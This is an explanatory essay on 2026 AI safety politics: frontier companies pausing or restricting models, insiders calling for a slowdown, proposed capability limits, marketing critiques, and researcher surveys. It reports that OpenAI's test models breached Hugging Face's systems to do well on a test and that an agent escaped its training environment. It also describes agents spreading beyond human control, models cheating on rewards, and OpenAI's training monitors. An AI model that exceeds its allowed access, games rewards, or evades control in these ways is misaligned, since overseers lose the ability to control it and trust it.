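In April 2026, six weeks after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic decided not to offer its most powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their systems before criminals had anything similar. Giving up a valuable public release is strong evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Amodei later wrote that the model had revealed "very real risks to cybersecurity", including risks to banks and critical infrastructure.

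Anthropic's framework didn't require this. Williams and Freund noted that the rewritten version no longer mentioned cyberattacks. Anthropic acted carefully despite its weak promise, while OpenAI had not given its superalignment team the computing power it had firmly promised.

Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating to advertise the model. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Anthropic's caution was therefore reasonable, even if the company also welcomed the publicity.

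The restriction was also temporary. It gave software companies about two months to fix flaws before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Anthropic added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

The government required some of the restraint that followed. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. The Trump administration also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

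### OpenAI pauses some of its work

OpenAI went further in August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It stopped some of its development on safety grounds, for the first time according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what stopped and what didn't:

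| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused them right after the breach, then restarted them case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release | Paused it for two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still had it on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs continued |
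| Other training and testing of Astra, its next model | Continued some of it, and kept much of the rest paused until it could move the work to more secure systems |

OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its training. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which investigate what the model was doing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is substantial, but it isn't comparable with the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023, which was for research.

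The pause was short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) stressed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, although every major AI company had reported cyber incidents by then.

### Had OpenAI reached its own threshold?

OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model would reach this threshold if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

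Some outside experts told Fortune that the July breach might already have crossed this line. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw, apparently only to do well on the test. That sounds a lot like the second description, but whether it qualifies depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the attack was. One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and locked away after the breach.

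OpenAI's judgement of Astra, which wasn't involved in the breach, changed over four weeks:

- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical abilities.
- On 18 August, when it described the pause, OpenAI said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Fortune reported this as if OpenAI had already decided that it did.
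- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and called it the first model to do so.
- On 3 September OpenAI released it, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

So by OpenAI's account, it hadn't reached the threshold when it paused. By the time it decided that Astra was Critical, it had new safeguards and was two days from releasing the model. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and had limited access to the model's most powerful hacking tools (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

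This may have complied with the wording of the framework, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. But a company that decides for itself when a model is Critical can delay that decision until the safeguards are ready, so that the halt never applies. Williams and Freund had described a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy. In OpenAI's favour, it imposed its strictest security on Astra when it only suspected that the model was Critical, and told the public about its suspicion.

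Outside auditors would make these decisions easier to trust. Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Leading the Future had campaigned against, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI told Axios it was working on safeguards governments didn't yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

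On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

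The three researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

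Both accounts could be partly true. Frontier companies have good reasons to protect their secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But outside testers need information from employees, and a company could use a broad secrecy rule to punish an employee for telling them something inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing what the researchers sent to METR and what the rules allowed.

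OpenAI's past conduct makes the suspicion understandable. Until May 2024 it had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it, and Sam Altman apologised. Whatever the reason for the firings, they could make other employees more cautious about talking to outside testers, because those who can't check the details will probably assume that talking is risky.

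### The statement on Anthropic

Anthropic had the best grade in the Safety Index, but on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop the promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the center's *AISN #86* (2026).

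Amodei had signed the same group's statement on extinction three years earlier, so this was a striking change in Anthropic's relations with people who worry about catastrophe. But The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists accelerationists as well as safety researchers among the signatories. An accelerationist might sign because they think Anthropic is hypocritical or resent its support for regulation. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people fear that Anthropic will cause a disaster.

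One signatory was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, whose Index ranks Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because the most careful of nine companies can still be doing something dangerous. Anthropic got only a D+ for existential safety.

Anthropic argues in its defence that it makes the rest of the industry safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first, which gives his argument some support. Amodei admits that the strategy works best if Anthropic is the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole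 field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, so getting competitors to adopt them does not justify also pushing those competitors to develop AI faster.

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one.

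Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. His essay came out less than two weeks after the critics' statement, but he said the postponed work had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the critics published their statement. The delay was a real concession in a race where companies are only months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, though, so investors evidently didn't expect it to do much damage.

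Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction, but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with the model's safety and security by January.

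## Company insiders call for a slowdown, 2026

Anthropic's delay came near the end of a year in which AI company leaders and staff asked more and more directly for a way to slow the whole industry down. The warnings in 2023 had mostly been about future systems, but in 2026 insiders were worried because they could already see AI systems doing much of the work of building AI.

Dario Amodei gave the year's first major warning in a 38-page essay in January. He wrote that people were about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether their institutions could handle it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he later compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and complained that politics moved too slowly.

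### AI that builds AI

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" it. Anthropic also promised to help build the systems a credible pause would need but did not elaborate, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Anthropic based its case partly on its own data. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude was contributing more than 80% of the code in Anthropic's codebase and engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Jack Clark told CNN that he felt as if he were in a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The code figures probably make the change look bigger than it was, because a company can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and researchers also have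 to decide which experiments are worth running.

The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Suppose people need 12 months to develop a new model, and each model halves the time it takes to develop the next. The following models would take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on. No matter how many there were, they would all arrive within two years of the start of work on the first.

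But suppose that 6 of the original 12 months are spent on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for chips or for a long training run to finish. Only the other 6 months would shrink, so the next models would take 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months. Since no model would ever take less than 6 months, development could at most double in speed, and people would have a much better chance of keeping up. The case for a slowdown therefore depends a lot on how much of AI research AI can speed up.

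OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki made a similar request in a post quoted by The Decoder, calling for coordination that could include "slowing frontier development when needed". The post also listed building an automated AI researcher, the technology that made the request necessary, as one of OpenAI's three main goals.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for what the models could do.

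### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

A week after that disclosure, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

*Pacing the Frontier* asks only for tools to slow automated AI development, not for an actual slowdown. It names no particular tool, date or level of capability, and says simply that society "may need the option to buy time". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. The 2023 pause letter went much further, asking every lab to stop training its most powerful systems immediately.

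A simple model from game theory shows why the tools matter. Two companies each choose whether to pace or race, and these invented numbers show how well one of them does:

| | Its rival paces | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company paces | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

Racing earns a company one extra point whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point each, although they would each get 3 if both paced. A promise to pace doesn't help much, because each company gains by secretly breaking it.

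If the companies agree to pace and let inspectors check, a company that cheats has a probability *d* of getting caught and incurring a penalty *F*. On average it earns 4 − *dF* by cheating and 3 by keeping the agreement, so keeping it is better if *dF* is greater than 1. The penalty has to be more than 2 if inspectors would catch half of all cheats, and more than 10 if they would catch only one in ten. Better ways of detecting secret training would increase *d*, and laws or treaties would increase *F*. These roughly correspond to the "technical and governance tools" in the statement.

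A copy of the list from 28 July, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures:

| Employer | Signatures | Share | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind |
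| Meta | 62 | 5% | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
| Others | 18 | 2% | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines |

Anthropic employees supplied more than twice as many signatures as employees of Google and Meta combined, though both companies are far larger. The total is therefore much better evidence of opinion at Anthropic and OpenAI than across the industry. But the signatories also included people outside safety teams, such as a leader of OpenAI's pretraining systems, the head of Anthropic's coding product, a recruiter and someone who sells Claude to government agencies.

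Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement in 2023, but people at Meta signed the 2026 call for a slowdown, including its chief scientist, Zhao. Meta hired Zhao from OpenAI in 2025, so Zhao's signature may reflect Meta's hiring more than a change of mind at the company.

People also signed for different reasons, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many signatories fear extinction. Leo Gao of OpenAI feared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI gets so good at creating better AI that progress resembles a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". He thought slowing down was a matter of survival. Dawn Song of Meta was worried about AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI was going to be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about introducing it.

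Some bosses signed the call alongside their employees, whereas Google's employees were opposing management when they protested against Project Maven in 2018. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. Signing was therefore less risky for OpenAI employees than it might seem. Even so, almost a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous.

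### September

Calls for a slowdown became much stronger in September. On the 6th, three days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about machine intelligence. He recalled a night at the office in mid-2023, after early results on models that reason step by step had convinced him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter" than people. He now had a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at the same speed until AI was improving itself.

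Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold off on further scaling on its own if necessary, but that this wouldn't be enough. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had agreed on shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, was struck that industry leaders were coming to agree on this, though he expected international coordination to be a challenge.

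Another OpenAI employee, Dean Ball, had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was not a longtime critic of the industry. According to Axios, he described a more unusual danger, in which AI agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks outside human control. He thought a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier, but had apparently since decided that asking for tools wasn't enough. He told CNN that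 he was afraid of people using AI to make AI more intelligent, not of today's models.

Evan Hubinger, who had also signed the July statement, agreed with Coxon and posted his own estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next ten years. Coxon had been referring to the current decade, which had only about four years left. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

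Other current and former employees supported Coxon in posts that Zeteo collected. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, called his view a "common sentiment" among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more cautious, saying he didn't know how likely extinction was, but he saw several ways for AI to go badly and thought people would be lucky to avoid them all at the current pace. The posts don't show how common these fears are, because colleagues who dismissed them had much less reason to reply.

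Paul Christiano, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and others in 2016, gave a stronger warning than he had before. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

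Amodei published his own call for a slowdown the following weekend. In July he had signed a request for the option to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had advanced so quickly since about the summer.

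Amodei accepts much of Marc Andreessen's argument that delay causes deaths, but thinks that building the technology too fast would be reckless. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The essay is good evidence that Amodei had changed his mind about what companies should do, but weaker evidence that he had become more afraid, because he had been writing about the same dangers for years.

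OpenAI changed its public position on regulation the day after Coxon resigned. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was now pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and would support state laws until Congress acted. A mandatory requirement isn't necessarily a licence, so this doesn't quite contradict Altman's 2025 testimony against government approval, but OpenAI had spent much of 2024 and 2025 arguing for less regulation.

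### A limit on how capable AI can get

If companies are going to slow down together, they need to agree on what to measure. The US government's 2023 reporting rule used computing power, but training methods keep improving, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models every year. In November Pachocki proposed using perplexity instead, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

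A model reads a passage and, before seeing each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models use pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) If it gave the correct words the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{perplexity}=2^{L}$$

Here *L* is the loss, the average number of bits needed to record each word with the model's help. Suppose a passage has two words, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Recording them takes 1 bit and 3 bits, so the loss is 2 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and could record the passage in half as many bits.

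In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that each AI company promise not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, until it could understand and monitor their behaviour well enough. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress text. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

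In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure among several. He quoted a METR employee who wasn't sure it was exactly right for pacing but considered it much better than computing power alone.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the idea for the whole industry. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

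Brockman's name is surprising here because he was one of the main backers of Leading the Future, the political committee that campaigns for light regulation. Less than two weeks before the November proposal, Altman told the New York Times that he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but disagreed about the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

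Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where to put the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without inspections or penalties, a company would gain by secretly breaking its promise. They did argue that OpenAI had already incurred "a real competitive cost" by pausing some training and testing in September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI.

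Anthropic answered on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because it covers only the raw model after pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write code or solve science problems, which doesn't change the figure. A company that had reached the limit could therefore stop improving its pretraining and put all its effort into reinforcement learning. This might even make things worse, since a model trained with rewards can also learn to cheat to get them.

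Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game. For example, a company could choose a test passage that its model predicts unusually poorly and report a reassuringly high perplexity. Giving every company the same secret test would prevent this, but somebody would have to run it.

Amodei's second essay is more helpful on enforcement. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include risk assessments, testing and audits, and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators would be much more likely to notice a secret training run than an inspector who reads a company's published reports.

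### The opposition

Pacing AI development would need the federal government's help, and President Trump's position kept shifting. On 14 September, just after Amodei's first essay came out, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

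Trump became more willing to admit that AI is dangerous, but not to regulate it heavily. Still, a government that sets up task forces is probably easier to persuade than one that thinks the problem is a hoax.

On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the main argument against slowing down. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

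The July signatories asked for an international effort because each country, like each company, was under pressure not to slow down alone. Bessent had a strong argument against an American pause, which the signatories hadn't asked for. It is harder to say whether China would join an agreement and whether the United States could verify that China was complying. Some experts told Nolan that the two countries could use something like nuclear arms control. That might be harder with AI because Chinese companies publish powerful models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies.

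Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If Coxon is right that the companies don't know how to control such a system, it would be dangerous even if an American company built it first.

Money is another obstacle. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people outside the technology industry.

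The industry was still divided. Yann LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried, and Andreessen was still an optimist. Even companies that wanted some way to slow down disagreed about who should control it. When Anthropic announced in June that it would work on tools for a pause, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not "private companies acting alone".

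### Is it marketing?

Many people suspected that the warnings were a sales technique. Alexander separates three versions of this charge, and they need different evidence.

The simplest suspicion is that the warnings are hype, because customers might assume that an AI smart enough to kill everyone is also smart enough for ordinary work such as accounting. The timing in September gave some reason to suspect this. Within about a week, OpenAI released Astra, announced that it had an automated "research intern", published its chief scientist's warning and revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Quartz had already read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement".

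Some of the people who gave warnings gave up or risked a lot of money, though. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning, according to Alexander. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in 2024 when he left OpenAI and refused to promise never to criticise it. Both companies also told their competitors how well their models were learning and delayed some of their own work. Hype alone doesn't explain this well, because a company could get most of the publicity without giving anything up.

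Critics also accuse AI companies of talking about extinction to distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Experiments on ordinary readers have found little evidence that the warnings have this effect. Companies could still be trying to distract people and failing, but that would be a strange strategy to keep using.

Alexander thinks the most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies persuade the government that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few large, well-connected firms. He gives three reasons for rejecting all of these charges.

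He first points out that experts who don't work for the companies are also worried. Most of the researchers in a survey he cites were academics, and over half of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Yoshua Bengio is probably his best example, since he spent his career at a university. Hinton is a less clear example because he worked at Google until he went public with his fears in 2023. Kokotajlo and Coxon had left their companies by the time they spoke most openly, but they had worked among people with similar worries, so their views aren't fully independent. LeCun, by contrast, has an AI company and says there is nothing to fear.

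He also points out that the leaders were giving these warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei discussed the danger in 2013, though he mostly doubted MIRI's scenarios, and by 2017 he had told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI companies and hoped they would cooperate. Altman's blog post about extinction also predates OpenAI. This makes it very unlikely that they invented the fear to sell a product, but they could sincerely believe in the danger and still choose to talk about it when that helps their companies.

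Alexander also thinks such plots would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that tells the government its product might kill everyone could easily end up with rules it doesn't want.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball says he thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. If so, proving that Amodei or Coxon is sincere wouldn't answer his criticism. He also complains that journalists rarely ask where fears about AI come from, and assume that the people who build it know best what it will do.

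Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting the fate of civilisation. But he overstates the industry's role when he calls the fear of extinction a story it imposed on everyone else. Ball himself cites Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who spread that fear without working for a technology company.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A company in the lead might well want a slowdown because it would preserve that lead.

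Whether a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on its design. An agreed limit on capability would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI most, because they would reach it first and have to wait while others caught up. But rules that required every developer to pay for costly audits, or banned newcomers from training large models, would protect the companies already in front. Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to a capability limit, but it leaves out too much detail to rule out rules that protect the leaders.

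The companies' lobbying is a better test of their concern about safety than their essays are. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, accused technology companies of "a long history" of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits in several states. Fortune (2026) had reported in April that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future and that Lehane was considered a force behind it. In September, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for mandatory safety rules.

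Bores's point counts against the simplest form of the capture theory. If OpenAI wanted expensive rules to crush its smaller competitors, it should have welcomed mandatory audits, which it could easily afford. But his point also gives reason to doubt OpenAI's stated support for regulation. Most likely, at least some of OpenAI's leaders are worried about AI and also want to keep control over which rules apply to them. Anthropic has a somewhat better record, since it supported California's disclosure law in 2025 before legislators passed it, though it had earlier asked for a weaker version of the bill.

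Anthropic's stock listing gave it the most obvious financial motive. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion, and began trading on 19 November. It was the biggest initial public offering on record, and the shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. The warnings evidently hadn't frightened investors away, and may have reassured some of them that the technology was powerful.

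But if Anthropic had only wanted a high share price, it took a risk by telling investors two months earlier that it should improve its products more slowly. American companies also have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares to the public, so Anthropic couldn't have stayed silent about the dangers altogether. Amodei called for pacing again, and delayed Anthropic's next model, after the company had sold the shares.

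The listing also made it easier to see how much money Anthropic's employees had at stake. In September, employee Drake Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and promised that the fear wasn't "galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do that once the shares were worth billions. The question is fair, but an employee giving up all his shares wouldn't slow the industry unless the other companies slowed down too.

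## What surveys of AI researchers show, 2016 to 2026

People can't use an anonymous survey to sell a product or protect their jobs, as they could with an essay or petition. No survey like this covers the staff of the frontier companies. But AI Impacts asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and their belief in existential risk doesn't seem to have fallen overall. Answers to one question clearly fell between 2022 and 2023, but answers to two questions that were more directly about extinction did not, and the 2024 answers were about as high as before, or higher.

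### Who answered

The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at those two or at four other conferences and journals, and offered each $50 to take part. The latest results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from 2024.

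| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | About 17% | 15% | Probably under 8% |
| Wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more | 48% | 69% | 70% | 72% |

The 2024 response rate is an estimate based on a remark by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, that invitations went to tens of thousands of people. The rate has fallen with each survey, so the people who answer may differ more from those who don't.

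The last row shows the clearest change in eight years, and it probably understates how much opinion moved. The question asks whether society should prioritise safety research more than it currently does. In 2016, the field consisted of a few tiny nonprofits and a handful of company researchers. By 2024, several companies had safety teams and two governments had set up safety institutes, yet an even larger share of researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority.

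This doesn't mean that 72% of researchers fear extinction, because AI Impacts defines safety research as any work that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI. Its examples include policy research and mathematical proofs that software works as intended. In 2023 it told some respondents that work on bias counted too, and their answers were nearly the same as the other respondents'.

### The same questions, year by year

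AI Impacts asks about catastrophe in two ways. In one question, it asks respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents instead get a version about people's inability to control advanced AI causing that outcome. In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, limited to the next 100 years.

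Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the answers from 2022 and 2023:

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
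| The same, from inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers are very worried. In 2023 about one in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 25%.

The table also shows why it is risky to compare answers to different questions. An advanced AI escaping human control and destroying humanity is one way that advances in AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than the broader outcome. Yet the question about control got higher answers in both years. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong seems to make disaster feel more likely. Comparing the broad question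 from one year with the narrow question from the next would make the median appear to double, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Only the "extremely bad" question is available for 2016, and its median answer was also 5%. But the median can stay at 5% even when many respondents change their answers, because people tend to choose round numbers.

### The drop in 2023

The share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a drop that is not visible in the median. With samples of this size, random variation alone would usually produce a difference of less than five percentage points, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

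This is the best evidence in these surveys that researchers became less worried. The timing is surprising because AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey in October, a year after the previous one and five months after the statement on extinction.

The wider pool of researchers doesn't seem to explain it. Where Grace and colleagues checked, people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the whole 2023 sample. AI Impacts had also changed the order of some questions, which could have affected the answers.

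The average probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome also fell slightly, so their answers had moved toward the middle of the scale. After a year of chatbots that were impressive, useful and often wrong, some researchers may have concluded that neither extreme would happen. If so, they had become less confident in dramatic predictions of every kind, and reduced fear was only part of the change.

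Answers to the direct questions about extinction barely changed. These questions are a better guide to existential risk, because "extremely bad" could include a lasting dictatorship or a terrible war. But only 149 people answered the main version in 2022, so that year's mean could easily be off by three or four points, and a small rise or fall could have gone unnoticed.

### What the 2024 survey adds

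Alexander reports that over half of the 2024 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The median was therefore at least 10%.

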